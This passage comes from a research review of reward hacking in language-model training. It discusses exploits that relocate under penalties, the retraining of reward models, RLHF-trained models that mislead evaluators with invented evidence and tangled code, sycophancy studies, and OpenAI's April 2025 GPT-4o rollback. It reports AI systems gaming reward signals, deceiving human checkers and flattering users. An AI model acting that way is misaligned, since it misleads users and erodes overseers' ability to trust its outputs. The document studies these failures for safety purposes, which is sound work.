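| Writing, with penalties | 62.1 | 60.8 | 60.5 | 10.93 |

Without penalties, the reward model's score kept rising while the benchmark score peaked and fell. With penalties, the benchmark score stayed close to its peak.

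The runs with penalties ended at lower reward model scores, so comparing final results would not fairly test whether the penalties only relocated exploits. But in the counselling run without penalties, the reward model score rose steadily to 1.00, so it must have passed 0.92. The benchmark score at that point was presumably no higher than 3.69, the best at any checkpoint. The run with penalties averaged 3.84 at the same reward model score. By the same reasoning, the writing run with penalties averaged 60.8, compared with at most 58.9 without them. At an equal reward model score, true quality was therefore higher with the penalties in both tasks, so the claim that constraints *only* relocate exploits is too strong here.

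The margins are modest, and each comes from a single run with penalties and a single run without. In counselling, the run with penalties beat the best checkpoint without them by 0.15 points on the six-point scale. Nearly half of that lead comes from one criterion, which marks down repeated phrases and formulaic structure, and the lead on the therapeutic relationship is only 0.03. No people marked the results, and the model that proposed the penalties also marked the benchmarks. To check for bias, Baldo and colleagues had two other models mark the same counselling sessions, and both gave the run with penalties a similar or larger lead.

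### How the exploits moved

In the runs without penalties, the model developed some conspicuous habits. By the end, about 60% of counselling replies to new prompts began with "Okay", up from almost none. In the writing task, nearly all the stories contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. Some habits also spread to the model's reasoning, which was never given to the reward model. The share of reasoning texts that named the online forum the prompts came from rose from 1% to 59%.

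A limit on KL divergence might not have stopped the "Okay" habit. If the original model opened 1% of its replies that way, raising the share to 60% would require a divergence of only about 2.1 nats, roughly what keeping the best of 21 drafts produces. "Okay" is also an ordinary way to start a reply.

The dated list of penalties shows which flaws appeared after earlier ones were penalised. In the writing task, the first penalties were for contradictory dialogue that sounded profound (step 10) and garbled words (step 15), followed by several for excessive length. By step 95 the model was writing villains who gave up their beliefs after one short speech, and by step 135 it was ending stories with the discovery that the hero's guilty act had secretly saved lives. In counselling, the list began with telling patients what they had just realised (step 5) and later included asking several questions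 at once (step 37), offering a menu of options (step 97) and giving overly detailed instructions (step 187). New flaws were still appearing near the end of both runs.

Penalties made many habits rarer but did not eliminate them all. At the end of training, counselling replies had on average more than four of the listed flaws with the reward model alone and fewer than two with Dynalize. The model that counted these flaws had also applied the penalties during training, so it could miss flaws that training had made harder for it to detect. The outside benchmarks are better evidence that the replies improved.

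Training on whole conversations didn't solve the problem either. In another counselling experiment, the model wrote up to four replies to a simulated patient, so the reward model could see the earlier replies and might have scored the repetition lower. Without the penalties, the benchmark score still rose and then fell, and some of the same flaws appeared, such as asking several questions at once.

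### Retraining the reward model

Baldo and colleagues used a list of exploits and thousands of examples to try to correct the reward model for the counselling task. They paired replies that had at least one listed flaw with flawless, high-scoring replies to the same prompts, added about 15,000 of these pairs to the original 30,000, and trained a new reward model. Its accuracy on test comparisons was almost unchanged, at 78.6% compared with 78.5% for the original model.

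When a language model was trained on the new reward model alone, the benchmark score again rose and then fell while the reward model's score kept rising. Most of the flaws were new. The old reward model had encouraged long, elaborate replies, and now some replies were too short. One penalty was for ending conversations with a single cold word, such as "Night." But two old flaws came back, asking several questions at once and repeating the patient's words, even though similar replies were labelled as worse in the new training data.

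This may be partly because they required each preferred reply to score in the top quarter under the old reward model. The new pairs could therefore correct the listed flaws while preserving any unlisted bias. Bukharin and colleagues also used preferred answers that scored above average, and in their experiment retraining did stop the search. But their attacks were far stranger than these counselling habits, which may have made it easier to train a reward model to reject them.

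### What follows a correction for length

Length is one of the easiest exploits to see and measure, so developers often correct for it first. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026) trained a small model to predict the next thing a person would say in an everyday conversation. A judge model rewarded replies for matching the meaning of the real reply and including all its information. The judge's scores rose throughout training, but the replies became less human. Two people compared 100 replies from each model with the real ones. The untrained model won 36.5% of its comparisons, and the models trained on the judge's scores won none.

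The replies became very long, repeated earlier turns word for word, asked needless questions and put several possible answers in brackets. Adding filters and a reward based on length stopped some of the simpler exploits but introduced others. The researchers give no figures for the quality of the replies before and after this correction, so the result is evidence that the exploits changed, but it can't show whether the error shrank. Something similar happened in two cases described earlier, when some reward models corrected for length began to favour short answers, and when a bonus for naturalness became a second score to exploit.

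Other work suggests that a correction can do more than replace one exploit with another. *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment* (2025) changes how the reward model learns from comparisons, to make it more robust on unfamiliar text. Language models trained with this reward model wrote answers 40% shorter, and their win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, an automatic benchmark of chat answers, rose by 7%. If a new exploit had fully replaced the extra length, the win rate should not have improved, unless the benchmark's judge also rewarded the new exploit.

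Gandhi and colleagues found an even simpler remedy for their task. They trained the model, without a judge, to raise the probability of the real human replies, and its win rate rose to between 47% and 50%. This works because the human replies define the goal. A counselling system or a story writer usually has to do better than a typical reply, so copying existing replies would not be enough.

### Whether the remaining exploits are harder to notice

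Blocking obvious exploits could leave behind a smaller error that is harder to detect. The step from gibberish to readable text supports this worry. Anyone can reject a jumble of programming terms at a glance. In one pair from RewardHackBench, a tenant asks how to fight an eviction after withholding rent, and the flawed answer cites legal authority that is invented or doesn't support the point. A reader would have to look up the sources to find the problem.

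*Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (2022) comes closest to a measurement. Hired workers tried to find texts that a safety classifier misjudged. After the researchers retrained the classifier on the texts the workers found, finding a new failure took about twice as long, 44 minutes instead of 20, or 26 instead of 13 with a tool to help them. The remaining failures were harder to find, which protects against a limited search, but the study did not measure whether a reader who came across one would be less likely to notice it.

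The dated penalties from Dynalize are weak evidence that flaws become subtler as optimisation continues. In the stories, the penalties do seem to progress from garbled words to faults of plot. But the model that wrote them was told to skip flaws already on the list and could add only one at a time, so it would tend to list the most obvious flaws first even if the text never became subtler. The counselling list shows no clear progression, since the model added a penalty for too many dashes, which any reader can see, as late as step 152.

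Some exploits are hard to notice because no single reply contains a mistake. If a counsellor starts one reply with "Okay", a patient or reviewer who reads only that reply has no reason to object. The habit becomes visible when someone compares many replies, as the model that proposed the penalties did. A filter that judges one text at a time would miss the habit unless someone had already set it up to check for it.

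A more capable judge can still resist some exploits that work on a weaker one. Gandhi and colleagues report that all the tricks their models learned worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5 than on the small judge used in training. Training against Claude would have cost too much, so the result doesn't show which exploits that training would have produced.

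## People as the flawed measure: fluent text that misleads its readers

A reward model learns to predict what people approve of, and people approve of some answers by mistake. If we treat human approval as the proxy, the error is the amount by which readers overrate a text. Keeping text natural does little to limit this error. Readers reject gibberish without any filter, so the answers they approve of, including the misleading ones, are nearly always ordinary writing.

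### More approval, about the same accuracy

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training on human feedback makes answers more convincing without making them more correct. In one task, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, a model wrote a program, which counted as correct only if it passed all the tests for the problem (34 on average).

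For the questions, they tried two reward models. One imitated people's judgements of this kind of answer, and the other learned from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare replies from two chatbots. For the programs, the reward was passing the two easiest tests, which stood in for the quick checks people make. This reward correlated with the evaluators' verdicts almost as closely (0.59) as those verdicts did with one another (0.63).

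Thirty-five experienced readers and ten students who knew Python then judged answers from before and after training, without knowing which were which. They had three minutes for each question and ten minutes for each program, could run the programs, and earned more for correct judgements. The sample covered 250 problems from each task.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
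|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column covers only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training. Correctness, the true value here, barely rose, so nearly all the extra approval was overestimate. If correctness didn't change at all, the first two columns imply that the share of all answers that were wrong but approved rose by about 11, 8 and 14 percentage points. With the task-specific reward, evaluators must also have rejected more correct answers, which explains why approval rose least where the error rate rose most.

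Before training, the question-answering model sometimes invented irrelevant evidence or switched from defending one answer to defending the other. After training, its invented quotations and statistics looked authoritative and its arguments stuck to one answer. A filter for natural writing might even have scored the later arguments higher. Training also made the wrong programs harder to read, with fewer separate functions and more tangled logic, yet they passed the tests that evaluators wrote. One of them passed all of those tests but only 26.8% of the official ones, while the program from before training passed 58.3% of the official ones.

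These results are in dispute. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, reviewed the code and concluded that major bugs made the training unrealistic and very prone to reward hacking, which may explain a large part of the findings. They corrected the problems in one experiment and found no evidence for the original claims. They don't dispute that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead people. Wen maintains that the set-up was realistic, according to a comment on *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, an earlier version of the critique.

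The bugs affect the training, not the evaluators' judgements. The study is therefore evidence that careful, paid readers can accept fluent wrong answers, but weak evidence that ordinary training produces more of them. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded the models only for being correct, accuracy improved and the models' wrong answers misled people much less often. This suggests that the flawed reward mattered, though it can't show whether a correctly implemented version of that reward would have had the same effect.

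### Flattering answers and correct ones

Sycophancy means seeking people's approval in unwanted ways, such as agreeing with a user who is wrong. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for it in the data that reward models learn from. They had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of replies that people had compared, using 23 features, and fitted a model that predicted people's choices from those features with 71.3% accuracy. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features. Each feature had a small effect, changing a reply's chance of winning a comparison by at most about six percentage points, and truthfulness also helped. But a search over many drafts can turn a small advantage into a large one, as the earlier flattery calculation showed.

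Sharma and colleagues also directly tested the choice between flattery and correction, using 266 misconceptions. A user stated a misconception and asked for a comment. The flattering reply was the best of 4,096 drafts from a model instructed to agree with the user. The preference model (another name for a reward model) used to train Claude 2 scored this reply above a bare correction 95% of the time, probably in part because it scores fuller answers higher. When the correction also explained why the user was wrong, it usually scored higher than the flattering reply, but for the hardest misconceptions the flattering reply still scored higher 45% of the time.

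Five crowd-workers compared each pair. They also tended to prefer the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They couldn't look anything up, and they hadn't stated the misconceptions themselves. A reply that agrees with one person's mistake can therefore win over someone else just by being persuasive.

In another test, the preference model selected the best of 4,096 drafts written by the model instructed to agree. For the hardest misconceptions, the selected draft was still sycophantic about 75% of the time, compared with about 25% for an ideal scorer that always preferred the truth. So for roughly half of these misconceptions, there was a truthful draft that the preference model did not select.

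Human judgement may be only part of the problem. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that language models acting as evaluators preferred sycophantic replies about 75% to 85% of the time, whereas people did so only about half the time. Better training on human choices could remove this extra bias, but any bias in those choices would remain, and a gold model trained on them would not reveal it.

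### When the reader is also the judge

Most labellers rate conversations they took no part in, whereas users of a deployed chatbot rate replies that may flatter them. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* studied this with people seeking advice about personal conflicts. Participants who received sycophantic advice rated it as better, trusted the system more and said they were more likely to return. They were also less willing to repair the conflict.

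An exploratory analysis in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) suggests this is because the sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person or that person's point of view.

If good advice should help repair the conflict, approval rose while true value fell. Some participants may have been right not to make the first move, so willingness to repair is only a rough measure of true value. But the ratings alone would not have shown a problem.

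The way an answer presents its evidence also matters. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) measured the share of answers that users judged correct but that were actually wrong:

false trust = wrong answers judged correct / all answers judged correct

False trust was very high when the explanation gave only an answer's strengths, and lowest when it gave both strengths and weaknesses. Both kinds of explanation can be ordinary prose, so a naturalness rule would not favour the more useful one.

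Studies of sycophancy are hard to compare. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, identify five main ways of measuring it and note that current research doesn't evaluate how people perceive the replies. A benchmark may therefore count replies that users don't find flattering and miss some that they do.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. In an example from Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a user claimed to feel like both a god and a prophet, and the model replied, "That's incredibly powerful."

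The update combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

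OpenAI's offline tests of the update generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, which gives a small number of users the new version and compares the results with those from the old one, and these users seemed to like the update. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy, and OpenAI's launch process had no test for it. OpenAI went ahead because users had responded well, a decision it later called wrong. The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began fully restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

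The A/B test was a poor check on the new reward because the two shared a source of error. OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, user preferences and usage patterns. If users give a thumbs-up to flattery, training on their ratings makes flattery more common, and testing on their ratings makes the change look like an improvement.

The incident shows that a sycophantic model can pass a large company's tests and please the users who try it. It is weaker evidence about the cause. Returning to the old version supports blaming the update as a whole, but not the thumbs ratings in particular, because OpenAI's account describes no version trained without them. OpenAI says only that each change "may have played a part" and had looked beneficial on its own. Fully testing how just three changes interact would require eight versions of the model. OpenAI also doesn't say in its account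 how closely training kept the model to its earlier behaviour, so the incident can't show whether a stronger KL penalty would have helped.

A controlled experiment with a similar reward supports the same conclusion. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) trained a model to earn "love" reactions from users and compared two weights for this reward with a baseline, using at least a million prompts for each version. The moderate weight raised the rate of love reactions by 9.7% and the aggressive weight by 28%, with the largest gains in emotional uses such as companionship and relationship support. The aggressive version also began ending conversations unnecessarily. Because the versions differed in the weight of one reward, the experiment is better evidence than the GPT-4o incident that the reward caused the change in behaviour, although the unwanted behaviour was not flattery.

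### Honest disagreement in the reference model

Ordinary text also contains corrections, refusals and blunt disagreement. A model that stays close to it must keep some of them, so a distance constraint limits how common flattery can become. Suppose the reference model flatters a mistaken user in a share p of its replies. Raising that share to q requires a KL divergence of at least

q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

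| Flattery in the reference model | Highest share within 1 nat | Nats needed to flatter every time |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 96% | 1.2 |
| 5% | 56% | 3.0 |
| 0.1% | 22% | 6.9 |

These are worst cases, in which training uses its whole KL budget to increase flattery. A small budget does limit flattery that starts out rare. But a budget of 7 nats, a little more than best-of-1,000 uses, would allow constant flattery in all three cases.

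The effect of staying close to a reference model therefore depends on which model is chosen. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 open models from five families at different stages of training. The tendency to drop a stated answer when the user objects was largely absent from the base models, which had only learned to predict text, but present in every model with further training. This supports keeping optimised text close to what a base model writes. But developers usually start reinforcement learning from a model that has already learned to act as an assistant, and staying close to that model preserves any sycophancy it already has. Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in Claude 2 before its reinforcement learning began.

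### Sycophancy at different distances

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, come closest to measuring how sycophancy changes with distance from the reference model. Their theory starts from the ideal KL-penalised model and sorts replies to a mistaken user into those that agree and those that correct. With β as the strength of the penalty, their result amounts to

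new odds of agreeing = old odds × (average of e^(U/β) over agreeing replies) / (average of e^(U/β) over correcting replies)

For example, suppose every agreeing reply scores one point more than every correcting one, and β is 0.25. The odds of agreeing then rise by a factor of about 55. A reference model that agrees with the user's mistake 5% of the time becomes one that agrees 74% of the time, but one that almost always corrects the mistake, agreeing just 0.1% of the time, reaches only about 5%.

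That protection depends on how the model behaves after the user replies, not on how confident it was beforehand. Yao and colleagues found that when an objection names an alternative answer, most of the models with further training give up high-confidence answers as often as low-confidence ones.

More optimisation doesn't always increase sycophancy. Suppose the reference model agrees with the user 20% of the time and every agreeing reply scores 1. Nine in ten corrections score 0, and the tenth, unusually well written, scores 3. With a strong penalty (β = 2), agreement rises to 23%, because agreeing replies score higher on average than corrections. With a weaker penalty (β = 0.5), agreement falls to 4%, because most replies are now the well-written corrections. If the few highest-scoring replies agreed with the user instead, stronger optimisation would increase agreement.

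Shapira and colleagues tested whether real reward models give higher scores to replies that agree with the user than to replies that correct the user. They collected 64 replies of each kind to each of many prompts in which a user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's answer. The agreeing replies had the higher average score for about 30% to 40% of the prompts, with similar proportions across three public reward models of about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters. The researchers used different instructions to produce the two sets of replies, so some of the difference may come from style, such as a more encouraging tone.

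They then ran best-of-n with a separate language model, increasing the number of drafts, n. Sycophancy rose with n on the prompts where the reward model favoured agreement, and fell on the others. Because the KL divergence of best-of-n increases with n, they were measuring sycophancy at increasing distances from that language model, though they did not fix the KL divergence directly. So the same constraint can limit harm on one prompt and hold back an improvement on another.

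Sharma and colleagues had found a similarly mixed pattern. Choosing the best of up to 32 drafts, which keeps the output distribution within about 2.5 nats of the reference model, made their model less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or repeat a user's mistake. During reinforcement learning, however, Claude 2 became more likely to repeat users' mistakes and to adjust its feedback to suit the user. The two methods were applied to different starting models and tested with different prompts, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the method.

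Shapira and colleagues propose limiting agreement itself. Their rule requires that the trained model agree with false beliefs no more often than the reference model does, and otherwise stay as close as possible to the ordinary result of training. Subtracting a penalty from the score of each agreeing reply achieves this:

penalty = β × ln(average of e^(U/β) over agreeing replies / average of e^(U/β) over correcting replies)

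The penalty is zero if the formula gives a negative number. Applying the penalty requires a program that can detect when a reply endorses a false belief, even if only by omission. Shapira and colleagues warn that any such detector will make mistakes and that training may exploit them.
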